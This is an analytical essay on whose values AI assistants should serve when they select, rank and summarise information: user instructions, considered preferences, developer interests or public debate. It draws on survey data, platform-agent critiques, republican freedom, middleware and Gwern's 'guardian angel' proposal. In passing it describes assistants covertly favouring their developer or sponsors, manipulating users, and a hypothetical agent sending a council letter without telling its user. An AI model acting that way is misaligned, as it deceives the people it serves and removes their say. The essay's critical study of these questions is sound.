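# Whose values an AI assistant should serve when it selects a person's information

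## How an AI assistant comes between a person and their information

An AI assistant here means a system that finds, selects, summarises or presents information for one user, either as its only function or as part of wider tasks such as shopping and handling mail. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the software that writes the answer at the top of a Google results page. What they present becomes part of the user's information diet, which is everything the user reads, sees and hears about the world over time. Nobody can read more than a small fraction of what exists, so someone or something has to select it. Newspaper editors, librarians, search engines and social media feeds did this long before AI assistants. Any selection favours some purposes over others, and the dispute is over whose values should govern an assistant's selection: the user's instructions, the values the user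 would hold on reflection, the developer's standards, or the needs of public debate.

Only a minority of people use AI assistants for news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets, put weekly use of standalone chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Use doubled in South Korea, to 14%, and in Greece, to 12%. It did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany, and Britain had the lowest figure of all, 4%. A companion chapter, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that only 1% of people call AI their main source of news and that 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, against 5% of the oldest. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 34% ask for summaries.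 A third ask whether another news source is reliable, so the chatbot evaluates sources it competes with as well as passing on their news.

These figures leave out the AI answers inside search engines, which reach people who never chose an assistant. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary above the ordinary links, for 51.5% of the queries in the subset that best represents real searches, but for only 8.1% of queries on trending topics. So assistants currently shape people's background knowledge more than the news they see each day.

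### The steps of selection

An assistant first needs a pool of information to select from. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,700 queries to compare Google's ordinary search with five systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity that write an answer instead of listing pages. The systems differed widely in where they looked. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with web search as an optional tool, typically consulted no pages and answered from what it had learned in training. It could name the capital of every country in a test set this way, but when asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it wrongly reported that he was alive. Google's AI Overviews relied heavily on the web, but on average 53% of the domains they consulted were outside the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were outside the top hundred.

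Business decisions also affect which sources an assistant can use. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 large publishers, among them the BBC, the *New York Times*, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited. All of them use a Google crawler setting to keep their material out of Gemini's training and citations. When the BBC is absent from a Gemini answer, the reason is therefore the BBC's choice about its own content, not the quality of its reporting or what the user asked for.

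An AI Overview displays three sources by default and keeps the rest behind a button, so ranking largely determines what the user sees. The top source came from one of the thousand most popular websites in 52.7% of queries for ordinary Google search, 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. AI Overviews also cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than ordinary search did. It is hard to judge from these figures whether the AI systems' sources are better or worse, because a less popular site may be more expert or less reliable. When the same researchers checked sources on American politicians against a credibility rating, which covered only about half of the sources, questionable ones made up 10.6% of those in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. A difference from ordinary search doesn't by itself prove distortion either, since the ordinary results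 of Google and Bing resembled each other even less than Google's links resembled its AI answers.

The assistant omits whatever ranks low enough. It then summarises the rest, deciding which claims to keep and how confidently to state them. Grossman and colleagues recorded a case in which a user asked who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, and an AI Overview named Paul as the winner hours before the fight took place. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim. Summaries also vary between runs. When Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that call for a yes, a no or neither, and repeated them five minutes later, the answer changed in up to 27% of cases.

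Framing covers the order of points, the tone, and whether the text takes a side. On debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming, a third of the AI Overviews in Grossman and colleagues' sample opened with an affirmative or negative answer, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The other side might still appear further down. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, a position paper on AI systems that act online for their users, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect control over presentation to matter as much as control over content. Unlike a list of links, an assistant that talks with its user can express approval or disapproval of the user's tastes and decisions.

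An assistant may also present information that nobody asked for, and choosing when to do so is part of the selection. Notice of a council vote, for example, is useful the day before the vote but nearly useless the day after. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington, describes assistants that suggest resources based on interests a user has shown or merely implied. It also describes an Amazon tool that continuously searches for products matching a description the user once wrote. Google Discover, a feed on mobile phones, shows articles without any query. Changes in such a feed's priorities affect publishers. Reach, a British newspaper group, told investors that its traffic from Discover fell by 46% in half a year as Google favoured videos and posts by ordinary users.

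Personalisation can enter at each of these steps. The assistant may draw on the user's own words, earlier conversations, stored memories and documents, or a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from a developer or deployer that users usually do not see. Sampson and Bogen single out user modelling as hard to inspect. In user modelling, a second AI system compresses a person's past behaviour into a long string of numbers. It is difficult to establish afterwards which traits those numbers capture, and harder still to give the user control over them.

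### Links, feeds and single answers

Search engines and social media feeds also find, rank and omit information, but they leave individual sources in view. On a page of ten links, the user can compare headlines from ten publishers and notice where they contradict each other. A feed is less orderly, but the user can easily scroll to the next item, which usually carries the name of whoever posted it. A single written answer merges the sources into one voice, and the user cannot tell whether a missing argument was absent from the web, was not retrieved, or was retrieved and then left out.

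The AI Overview is a halfway case, since the links remain underneath. In the panel data of *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked a result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They very rarely clicked the sources that the overview cited. The data are observational and do not show that the overview caused the drop. Google tends to produce overviews for long, specific questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. By contrast, 42% of people who use standalone chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original source. But this figure is self-reported, and the group includes an unusually large number of heavy news readers.

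The difference is one of degree, because people never used most of the alternatives on a results page. Kirsten and colleagues note that searchers rarely look past the tenth result and often don't look past the third. A written answer can draw on more pages than any person would open. One OpenAI search system covered 72% of the distinct concepts the researchers counted for trending queries, compared with 67% for Google's ordinary results. A user might reasonably prefer the answer, but they then depend on the assistant's selection and have less at hand to help them notice a bad one.

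### The parties with a stake

The user wants information. The developer, which trains the model, wants revenue and a good reputation. So does the deployer, which builds a product on a model, often another company's. Advertisers will pay for a place in the answer. Publishers supply much of the material and depend on visits to their sites. Google's search traffic to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the analytics company Chartbeat. Many in the industry blame AI answers, though the cause can't be determined from this figure alone. Governments make the rules, and some have their own messages to promote. Other people are affected too, including those who never use an assistant, because they share streets, elections and epidemics with those who do.

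Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) reduce these parties to four in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length paper led from Google DeepMind. They argue that alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the right goals and values, is "tetradic", a relation among the assistant, the user, the developer and society, although it is often presented as a relation between one system and one person. Companies and states both count as developers when they build assistants, and the paper expects both to have aims beyond serving users, commercial for companies and national for states. The assistant counts as a separate party, even though they assume it has no moral standing, because the goals it pursues in practice may differ from everybody else's. A recommender system, for instance, may nudge people towards behaviour that does them no good.

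On this account, an assistant is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and the paper lists six ways this can happen. The assistant may pursue its own goals at the expense of the user or of society. The developer may benefit at the expense of either. The user may benefit at the expense of society, or society at the expense of the user, as when a state restricts what people can do with the technology in the name of national security. Two more failures benefit nobody: a fault that harms the user, such as the false boxing result, and an unfair or destructive effect on society that no party wanted. Gabriel and colleagues deliberately leave out favouring the user over the developer. Strong privacy protection may deprive a company of valuable data, but they regard that as a commercial problem and not, by itself, a moral one.

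Almost everything then depends on what "disproportionately" means. An assistant that declines to help with a smear campaign favours society over its user, and few people would call it misaligned. The paper argues that the right proportions should come from principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation and actively endorses. It concedes that in practice developers often settle the principles in private, drawing on a mixture of policy guidelines, legal protocols and human rights documents. The scheme is also coarse for questions about information. It has no separate category for publishers or advertisers, so a newspaper's claim to payment for its reporting falls under "society", along with the reader's interest in getting the same reporting free.

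The four-way account covers the parties more fully than the assistant's position among them, which Kapoor and colleagues describe along three dimensions, each a matter of degree. The first runs from representative to go-between. A representative acts for one party, its principal, as a lawyer does for a client. A go-between moves back and forth between parties, as a matchmaker does, or Iago in *Othello*. The second dimension is whose interests the intermediary advances, and how much it takes for itself or for a third party. The third is how far the intermediary determines the relationship it mediates, which ranges from a neutral pipeline that carries whatever the parties put into it to an intermediary that fixes what is possible between them.

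These dimensions vary independently. A lawyer who takes money from the other side is still, on paper, the client's representative. Likewise, an assistant may belong to one user and remember personal details about them while earning commission on what it recommends. On the third dimension, a page of links is somewhere in the middle and a single answer is far towards the determining end, because a publisher whose work the assistant leaves out has no relationship with that reader at all. Kapoor and colleagues place today's digital platforms at the bad end of all three, as self-interested go-betweens that shape what they mediate. They worry that assistants controlled by the same companies will be the same, and they want assistants that act only for their users.

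### What the user wants

Even if an assistant served the user alone, its builders would still need evidence of what the user wants, and there are at least three kinds to choose from. A revealed preference is what a person chooses or clicks among the options they notice. A stated preference is what the person says they want, in a prompt or a settings page. A considered preference is what the person would choose with adequate information, a wider set of options and enough self-control. The same person may open celebrity gossip every evening, ask the assistant for more local politics, and have not yet heard of the planning decision they would care about most.

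Recommender systems mostly learn from behaviour. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, objects that they can therefore infer only the preferences people act on, "not the preferences we wish we had". He suggests that language models could do better by asking. A user could explain why a certain post is unwelcome, and the assistant could take account of second-order preferences (preferences about what to want). He also hopes that such assistants could work without continuous tracking. A year later, Sampson and Bogen found that Anthropic invites users to write down preferences for its assistant Claude to consider, but that developers can also infer preferences from behaviour without users seeing it, and that one product may do both.

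Whether an AI assistant selects information based on a person's clicks or their considered preferences affects their autonomy, which is their capacity to form and act on beliefs and aims they can endorse as their own. Following clicks can entrench a habit the person would like to lose. Following considered preferences avoids this, but someone must judge what the person would want under hypothetical conditions, and the person may disagree with that judgment.

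### An invented example

In this example, an assistant has four true items it could offer a user one morning. The scores, from 0 to 10, are invented. Considered value is how highly the user would rate an item on reflection, and civic value is how much the item would help the user take part in public decisions.

| Item | Likely click | Considered value | Sponsor payment | Civic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
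| Celebrity feud | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Council vote on the user's street | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Sponsored mattress review | 5 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Report against the user's view on a ballot measure | 2 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

Suppose an assistant can lead with a feud, a council vote, a mattress promotion or an unwelcome report. It would pick the feud to maximise clicks, the council vote to serve what the user values on reflection, the mattress promotion to maximise revenue, and the report to serve public debate. A fact-checker would pass all four selections because no item is false. If the assistant shows a list, its objective changes only the order, and the user can scroll, but if it offers a single item, the objective also determines which three the user never hears about.

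Real systems usually mix objectives, and the mixture can matter more than any one of them. If a system ranks by a weighted average of likely click and sponsor payment, the feud stays on top until payment counts for more than about 31%, when the mattress review overtakes it. Just above that weight, a developer could still truthfully say that the system ranks mostly by what users click. The ranking is less sensitive to the weights when a system mixes considered value with civic value. The council vote comes first and the ballot report second until civic value carries more than 60% of the weight. Defenders of the user's considered values and defenders of public debate would disagree about which item should come first, but both would put the feud and the mattress review at the bottom.

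A developer could fill in the column for clicks from logs and the column for payments from invoices. For the other two, somebody has to estimate what this user would value on reflection and what a public decision requires, and the developer can't check either estimate against a log.

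## The case for serving the user's own instructions

A developer can't look up in a log what a user would value on reflection, but it can ask. Some writers on AI assistants would make the user the assistant's only principal, so that the user's instructions about what to find, rank first or leave out would override the preferences of the developer, advertisers and everyone else. One reason is that users usually know better than a company why they want to read something. Another is that a company that earns money from attention or sales has its own motives for putting one item above another. The strongest argument is that a person who depends on a company to select their information is subject to that company's decisions, however well it currently treats them. This applies even if the company overcomes the first two problems by studying its users carefully and giving up advertising.

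### Four charges against recommender systems

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistants built on language models should replace the recommender systems that rank posts and videos on social media. A typical recommender first uses quick rules of thumb to collect candidate posts. A slower model then scores each post, usually with a weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and viewing time, predicted answers to user surveys, and checks against the platform's policies. A last pass adjusts the order, for example to avoid a run of similar posts. The paper makes four criticisms of this design.

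Supporters of this approach object first to mass surveillance. A conventional recommender infers what a post is like from the people who engaged with it, and what a user likes from other people who behaved similarly. To do this well, the platform has to log everyone's clicks, pauses and viewing time. Engineers can protect individual records, for instance by processing data on the user's phone, but the company still learns about the population as a whole, and people may still behave more cautiously because they know they are being monitored.

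The need for data also concentrates power. A platform with more users collects more data, which improves its recommendations, which attract more users. A few companies therefore decide what billions of people notice.

The third charge, narrow behaviourism, extends Lazar's earlier complaint that recommenders learn mostly from what people do. Many people complain about outrage online but still click on it. Recommenders also can't easily learn what people want for their society. Someone who wants public debate that helps a democracy make good decisions can't express that wish with a single click, but could tell an assistant about it in one sentence.

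The last charge is that recommenders weaken "attentional agency", people's ability to direct their attention deliberately and for reasons. A feed learns mostly from fast, automatic reactions, and a user who wants something different must either scroll for a long time until the system adapts or use crude tools such as muting a keyword. Other people's feeds matter too, because someone who believes that an algorithm directs their opponents' attention may attribute a sincere disagreement to manipulation.

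The paper describes the evidence that recommenders cause polarisation and similar harms as mixed, and rests its case on the argument that some practices are objectionable in themselves. This makes the case stronger, because someone who thinks that feeds change few votes can still object to the tracking. But the objections don't apply equally to AI assistants. A language model can identify an article's topic from its text, without data on a billion people's clicks, so developers can choose whether to use surveillance. Concentrated power is a harder problem, because a handful of companies could own the assistants, just as a handful own the feeds.

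Lazar and colleagues also consider two milder remedies. One is to drop algorithmic ranking and show posts from chosen accounts in chronological order, as some users of the social networks Mastodon and Bluesky prefer. Such a feed is easy to understand, but the user has to do all the sorting, and a good post from another time zone disappears under newer ones. The other is to give the recommender better signals. X's Community Notes, for example, ranks users' corrections partly by whether people with different political views approve of them. Lazar and colleagues think such experiments are worthwhile, but the platform would still own the data and set the objective.

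### An assistant that takes orders

Their alternative needs at least four modules. The first states the user's preferences and relevant societal values in a form the user can inspect and correct. The second records what the user's feed has recently contained, including how varied it was and which themes recurred. The third generates candidates, either from within a platform or by browsing the web. The fourth, a reasoning engine, uses the other three to rank the candidates and decide what to deliver.

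Suppose the user in the earlier example of the celebrity feud and the council vote writes: "Put local politics first, skip celebrity news, and show me good arguments against my own side." The preference statement stores this in plain language. The feed record shows that the past week's feed had six articles in favour of the user's position on the ballot measure and none against it. Candidate generation searches the council's website, two local papers and a mailing list. The reasoning engine puts the council vote first and the unwelcome ballot report second, and drops the feud and the mattress review. If the user asks why the ballot report is there, the assistant can point to the user's written request for opposing arguments, which the user can delete.

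Lazar and colleagues compare this with training a new human assistant, who can act on an instruction at once instead of inferring it from months of observation. Their examples are an agent that gathers new AI papers from archives and niche forums, so that a researcher doesn't have to follow X to find them, and an agent that keeps up with a user's friends across four social networks. They admit that a model's account of its reasoning does not yet perfectly match how it reached its answer. A user might therefore correct a stated reason that had little effect on the ranking.

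The proposal is also not purely about following the user's instructions. Its preference statement includes societal values, and it supports "value-aligned nudging". If the user writes those values down, they are further instructions, but if the developer writes them, the developer also has a say in the selection, and the proposal does not specify how much it should have.

One objection to relying on users' instructions is that people like feeds that ask nothing of them. Lazar and colleagues concede that there is "no easy solution" and say that designers must balance user input against effortless consumption. Their own evidence makes that balance look doubtful, because they note that only a small minority of users touch the controls that platforms already offer. If most people ignore a settings page, they may not bother to state their preferences either.

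They argue that the burden could be smaller than it looks, citing research in which recommenders that used written preference profiles performed about as well as a standard method based on behavioural data, and other research in which a model drew up a short profile from a conversation. The user could then correct a draft, which takes less effort than writing one. However, an assistant that writes the draft also decides what the user sees first and is likely to leave alone. If the user never edits the draft, the profile remains the developer's guess at their preferences.

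Users who don't bother to give instructions still keep their authority over the assistant. Similarly, a client who tells a lawyer very little is still the client, and the lawyer may not start working for the other side. The objection from burden shows that instructions won't cover every case and that someone must choose what the assistant does by default, but it doesn't show that a company may pursue its own ends when users are silent.

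Badly expressed instructions are easier to deal with. "Keep me informed about the election" doesn't specify which contests, how often, or whether opinion polls count. An assistant can ask, and a model that works in ordinary language can also distinguish a firm rule ("never show me graphic violence") from a mild preference ("less football"), neither of which is possible with clicks alone. This reply relies on what language models can already do, although Lazar and colleagues acknowledge the objection that models haven't yet kept track of one person's values reliably over long periods.

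### Platform agents and agent advocates

A clear instruction is of little use if the assistant quietly gives more weight to someone else's interests. Kapoor and colleagues, again including Lazar, distinguish two kinds of assistant by whose interests they serve. A platform agent belongs to a company that runs a platform or hopes to, and is designed to serve that company's interests. Users may guide it, but the company keeps final control. An agent advocate acts only in its user's interests. It might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, so that the user could see and control what it does with their data. Kapoor and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum and want to move as far towards advocates as safety allows.

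The difference would show up when interests conflict. Asked to compare mattresses, a platform agent might favour the company's own brand or a seller that shares its revenue. The user would be less likely to notice than on a shopping site, because they delegated the task to avoid doing the research. Kapoor and colleagues also fear more effective manipulation. Today's targeted advertising works on averages and has little effect on most individuals, but an assistant could draw on years of one person's conversations and know them as well as a close friend does. They published this in 2025 as a prediction about future assistants.

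*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that better technology would not remove the conflict. If a company rewards an assistant for keeping people on its service, improvements make the assistant better at keeping them there. The paper adds that bias can build up over a task with many steps. Choosing a default provider at one step and omitting a rival at another may each look reasonable, even though the final result consistently favours the company.

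Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to prevail unless someone intervenes. The large companies already have the users, whose feedback and records of work can help them build better agents. They have spent billions on AI models and want a return. They also have reason to build agents before a rival's agent takes their customers, and they can buy small competitors or undercut them. Newer companies such as OpenAI and xAI may not be an alternative, since Kapoor and colleagues believe they want to become platforms themselves. These reasons make it likely that large companies will control most assistants, but they are weaker evidence of how those companies will behave. A company that depends on subscriptions may earn more by following its users' instructions.

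Convenience strengthens the companies' position. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots from platform companies although alternatives exist, and that platform agents may well be easier to use and more secure. They reply that even some of the risks would justify promoting agent advocates. That is a good reason to make sure advocates exist, but it doesn't show that anyone would choose them.

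Kapoor and colleagues give a better answer elsewhere in the paper. They argue that platforms offer real value and that people accept the terms because they see no reasonable alternative, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they approve. The argument would be stronger if people switched when offered an equally convenient advocate. They also suggest that advocates could offer new conveniences. For example, an advocate could inspect an article behind a paywall, decide whether it is worth the price, and provably forget it if not, so that the publisher loses nothing. For now, both this ability and the advocate's loyalty are only design goals. Kapoor and colleagues write that nobody is close to making an agent reliably loyal to its principal, and that companies that start out building advocates may later find platform agents more profitable.

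### Why good behaviour is not enough

Kapoor and colleagues would object to a company's assistant even if it followed every instruction faithfully. If two parties depend on dealing with each other and can do so only through a self-interested go-between, both are subject to its arbitrary power. A newspaper that reaches its readers only through one company's assistant has to worry about what the company will do next month, and so do the readers. If each side had a representative bound to act in its interest, neither would be in that position.

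Kapoor and colleagues' argument closely matches Philip Pettit's account of freedom in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, though they do not cite him. "Republican" here refers to a tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the American and French revolutions. On Isaiah Berlin's more familiar view, a choice is free if nobody interferes with any of the options. Berlin compared the options to doors, all of which must be open, including the ones a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could close any of them at will, so the person can go where they like only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control and counts it as domination even if the doorkeeper never acts. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master, and a modern one is an employee whose employer can dismiss them at will.

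Pettit's account suits the selection of information particularly well because its notion of interference covers removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and misleading the person about it, which includes manipulating how they see it. A company that controls an assistant could drop an article from the answers or have the assistant describe it unfairly, and could do so for millions of users by editing a system prompt they never see. Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how easily and safely the powerful party could interfere. By that standard, a change that is easy to make and hidden from users is a serious form of control.

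Domination also requires dependence, and this part of the argument is weaker. A person with three assistants, a newspaper subscription and a library card can stop using any one of them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that most people do not experience today's platforms as an acute loss of freedom, because the rules are light and the penalties small. They expect this to change as assistants come to mediate nearly everything people do online. Few people get their news from chatbots, so assistants are still some way from having that role in news.

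Some philosophers argue that freedom from domination is just a reliable expectation that nobody will interfere, which a company with a long record of good conduct can provide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Pettit replies that a person with an exceptionally kind master has that security but still has a master. The remedy is to limit the master's power or the other person's dependence, not to improve the master's character. On this reasoning, a company's published promise to treat users fairly does not free them from domination if the company can withdraw the promise at will.

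However, this argument does not fully support an assistant that obeys the user alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two accounts of when power stops being arbitrary. The first requires only that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control the power. The second requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A strict and well-enforced law on how assistants rank information could satisfy the first account, and perhaps the second if the public controlled the lawmakers. Kapoor and colleagues consider comprehensive AI legislation in the United States very unlikely, but that is a judgement about politics and leaves open whether a good law would prevent arbitrary power.

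Even people who are not dominated have a reason to want personal control. In a community that regulated every detail of life by known and fair rules, nobody would be subject to anyone's whim, but people would have almost no choices of their own, and most would not want to live there. Similarly, a selection of news that perfectly followed known and fair rules could leave readers with no say in what they read, and many would want one.

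Pettit also has an example that helps with impulsive instructions. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob then has power over Andrea, but it isn't arbitrary, because he is carrying out her orders. A user could similarly tell an assistant to withhold celebrity news until the next morning, whatever they ask for at midnight. The assistant would refuse the midnight request on the user's own authority, so no developer would need to judge what is good for them. The argument is sound, but it covers only the impulses that people foresee. If someone never thought to set such a rule, the assistant must either obey the impulse or appeal to what the person would want on reflection, which is a different standard from following their instructions.

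### Middleware and what held it back

Before language models could do this work, the main proposal for giving users such control was middleware, third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content on the user's behalf. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama brought the idea to wide attention in 2020, and he summarised it in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021). *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as an independent fact-checking service for tweets, a choice of news feeds on Facebook, and a filter that moves sustainable domestic products up Amazon's search results.

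Fukuyama (2021) also worried about standby control, though he did not use the term. In *The Future of Platform Power*, he was glad that Twitter and Facebook had removed Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but troubled that private companies could silence a major political voice. He asked those who relied on the platforms to protect democracy how they would feel if someone like the media owner Rupert Murdoch controlled Twitter instead of Jack Dorsey. Elon Musk bought the company the following year. Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel also compared the platforms' power to a loaded gun on a table, according to Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology*. The people sitting there now may never fire it, but someone worse could pick it up.

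Middleware has made little progress. Lazar and colleagues attribute this to the platforms' control of behavioural data. An outside service needs the data to rank as well as the platform does, and the platforms refuse to share it, citing both competition and data protection law. Fukuyama had foreseen other obstacles. Small firms would struggle to process so much content, and they would have no obvious way to pay for it unless regulators made the platforms share advertising revenue. Facebook posts mostly circulate among friends, so a filter might need permission from all of a user's friends. By July 2021 his group thought only a light version was politically feasible, such as adding credibility labels to what the platform already shows. Hogg and colleagues reported three years later that middleware on the big platforms still depended on the platforms' cooperation, and that X had become less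 open to it.

Bluesky, which lets users choose among custom feeds, is an exception that Lazar and colleagues mention only in passing, but it could help test their explanation. If few people used custom feeds even on a network designed to allow them, withheld data could hardly be the main obstacle, and users' reluctance to choose would look more important. Lazar and colleagues give no usage figures that would settle this.

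Fukuyama asked in 2021 whether artificial intelligence might let small providers filter such a mass of content, and answered, "We do not know." Lazar and colleagues now think it can. A language model judges a post by reading it, so the provider does not need the platform's logs, and an agent that browses the web like a person can collect posts without the platform's help. Speakers in Columbia News' *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control* described ad blockers as an early case of users changing what platforms deliver to them.

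Zhang and colleagues are less confident that agents can manage without cooperation. They favour a personal agent on the user's device that makes the final decisions while online services supply the options. But they think software that imitates a person's taps and clicks is too fragile for serious tasks, and they want platforms to open proper interfaces in return for well-matched customers. An agent that only reads public pages needs less help than one that books flights, but a platform or publisher can still try to block it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask competition regulators to stop platforms from shutting agents out, so their proposal depends on political support, much as middleware did.

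Even a successful agent could recreate the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that whoever supplies the agent can set its defaults and influence which services the user discovers. Some of them work for the phone maker Huawei, which would be well placed to become such a supplier. The researchers say users must be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences and take their stored personal history to another provider. Otherwise, they expect the supplier to have the same incentive to profit from users' attention as earlier platforms had.

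## The case for serving the user's considered values and interests

Users can't ask about a planning decision they have never heard of, and they may regret an instruction they gave at the end of a bad day. Some writers therefore want assistants to consider more than instructions and serve either the user's considered preferences or the user's interests, meaning what is good for them whether or not they would choose it. These standards can conflict with each other and with the instructions.

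Suppose the council in the opening example is about to vote on replacing the parking spaces on the user's street with a cycle lane. The user owns a shop there, believes strongly in cycling, and told the assistant last week to leave out local politics. An assistant that follows the instruction omits the vote. If it follows the user's considered values, it reports the vote and explains how residents can speak in favour of the lane. If it follows the user's financial interest, it warns that the shop may lose customers who come by car and explains how to object. Both reports could be true, so the choice of standard affects how the assistant frames information as well as what it selects.

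Lawyers disagree in a similar way about what loyalty requires. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for engineers, distinguish an obedience model, on which a loyal agent follows directions, from a best-interests model, on which the agent uses discretion to serve the other person. They point out that instructions to a complex system never cover everything it has to do, and that the system's design can influence which instructions people give. One of their examples is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time. Few users would object to this departure from their command, because it is brief and protects them from a slip. It is harder to say whether the shop owner's ban on local politics was a slip.

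### A model trained to imitate its user

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes replacing the general-purpose assistant with a model that reproduces one person's personality, values and preferences. He complains that today's chatbots have the same personality for everyone, rarely ask users about themselves, and remember little more than simple facts such as where someone lives. They are also trained to suit an average person. He cites a study in which people disagreed about which summary was better in up to 35% of cases, and the researchers took this as a reason to let a model judge instead.

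Gwern calls his alternative a guardian angel. It would start from a model that no company had yet turned into a chatbot. The developer would train it as language models are ordinarily trained, to predict what comes next in a text, but on one user's emails, chats and documents. Training would continue during use through a technique called dynamic evaluation, which updates the model's parameters with each new piece of text, so a correction has a lasting effect. Gwern estimates that this costs more than three times as much as running a model with fixed parameters, and he thinks designers should aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month.

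Gwern expects the model to learn more from questions than from records, because daily life is repetitive and reveals little about a person's deeper preferences. Several versions of the model would predict the user's answers to possible questions, and the system would ask the questions on which the versions disagreed. Well-chosen questions can be very efficient. Suppose the model needs to learn how close to home a story must be before the user cares, on a scale with 1,000 steps. If the user answers consistently, ten questions are enough, because each question about the midpoint halves the remaining range. Gwern expects the system to ask many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day.

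In the shop owner's case, the model could ask whether the ban on local politics covers a vote on their own street, but the question would tell them about the vote. An assistant can't ask whether someone wants to know something without revealing that there is something to know, so a policy of asking when unsure already departs slightly from obedience.

Gwern's main argument concerns the principal-agent problem, which arises when an agent acts for someone else, the principal, but has different aims or knows things the principal doesn't. The usual remedies are contracts, supervision and penalties. Gwern would instead give the agent the principal's own aims, so that there is less to supervise. He claims only that this "weakly solves" the problem. Developers would also not have to decide which values are good in general, because the model can ask its user. He speculates that such a model would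 resist prompt injection, in which an assistant wrongly treats text in a web page or message as an instruction, because it would disregard a stranger's commands as a wary reader disregards a phishing email.

All of this depends on accurate imitation, and the evidence that models can achieve it is mixed. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, cites an experiment in which readers could not reliably tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a model trained on his works. But Dennett wrote more, and more systematically, than most people do. Gwern has also written a great deal, yet he finds that current chatbots imitate him worse than GPT-3 did in 2020. He blames the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and in 2026 he began exploring a prototype based on his own writing to see whether his approach does better. He knows of no existing service he would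 accept as a guardian angel.

Even an accurate imitation of users would capture what they say rather than what they would endorse. The theoretical guarantees that Gwern relies on limit how far a model departs from the answers its user would give, so if the user answers impatiently, the model converges on impatient answers. For this reason, Benthall and Shekman advise against training a system meant to serve people's best interests directly on their behaviour or feedback.

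They also advise against the continual learning that Gwern considers essential. A system that keeps revising its picture of the user's goals while it operates can influence the evidence it learns from. An assistant that shows only celebrity news, for example, will collect evidence that its user reads celebrity news. Gwern favors continual learning because a fixed model repeats its mistakes and cannot adapt when a person changes. Both concerns are reasonable, and the choice depends on whether developers can tell changes that began with the user from changes that the system caused.

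Gwern answers the charge of paternalism, that someone else would be deciding what the user really wants, with a principle he calls "mental sovereignty". Under it, a guardian angel may guide its user only in ways that derive from the user. He rules out even guidance based on a developer's code of values or an appeal to social harmony. The user's answers settle every question about what the user wants. This protects the user from the developer but provides no independent check when the user misjudges their own wishes.

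The objection that imitation freezes a person's present values is harder for him to answer. He anticipates it, and requires a guardian angel to help its user develop, so that the user gives it something worthwhile to imitate. He also accepts some change in the model's values if it is too slow to matter much within a lifetime. But a model trained to predict what someone would write does best when its output resembles their past writing, and very little of that writing reflects a conviction formed last month. Continual updating helps once the user has expressed the new view, but before that, they may need to come across something they would not previously have chosen.

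This risk applies to Gwern's suggestion that people could delegate political participation to their guardian angels, which would consult them only when uncertain. A model confident that the shop owner supports cycle lanes could send the council a letter in favour without mentioning the vote to them. The shop owner would then never learn about the parking spaces, which might have changed their mind. A model that predicted their existing opinion more accurately would give them fewer chances to reconsider it.

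### The person a user wants to become

Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, wants an AI advisor to help people live better by their own standards. His advisor would draw on interviews, questionnaires and possibly online behaviour to keep two profiles of the user: a digital duplicate, which represents them as they are, and an aspirational self, the person they want to be. It would give whatever advice seemed most likely to bring the user closer to that aspirational self. If the shop owner skips council news but wants to be an active neighbour, this advisor has a reason to mention the vote, while an exact imitation of the owner might not.

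Lang prefers this to an advisor with a built-in creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. People have little reason to choose such an advisor unless they already share its values, and its values can't change when theirs do. Personal advice also suits decisions that no general principle settles, such as whether to become a lawyer or a botanist.

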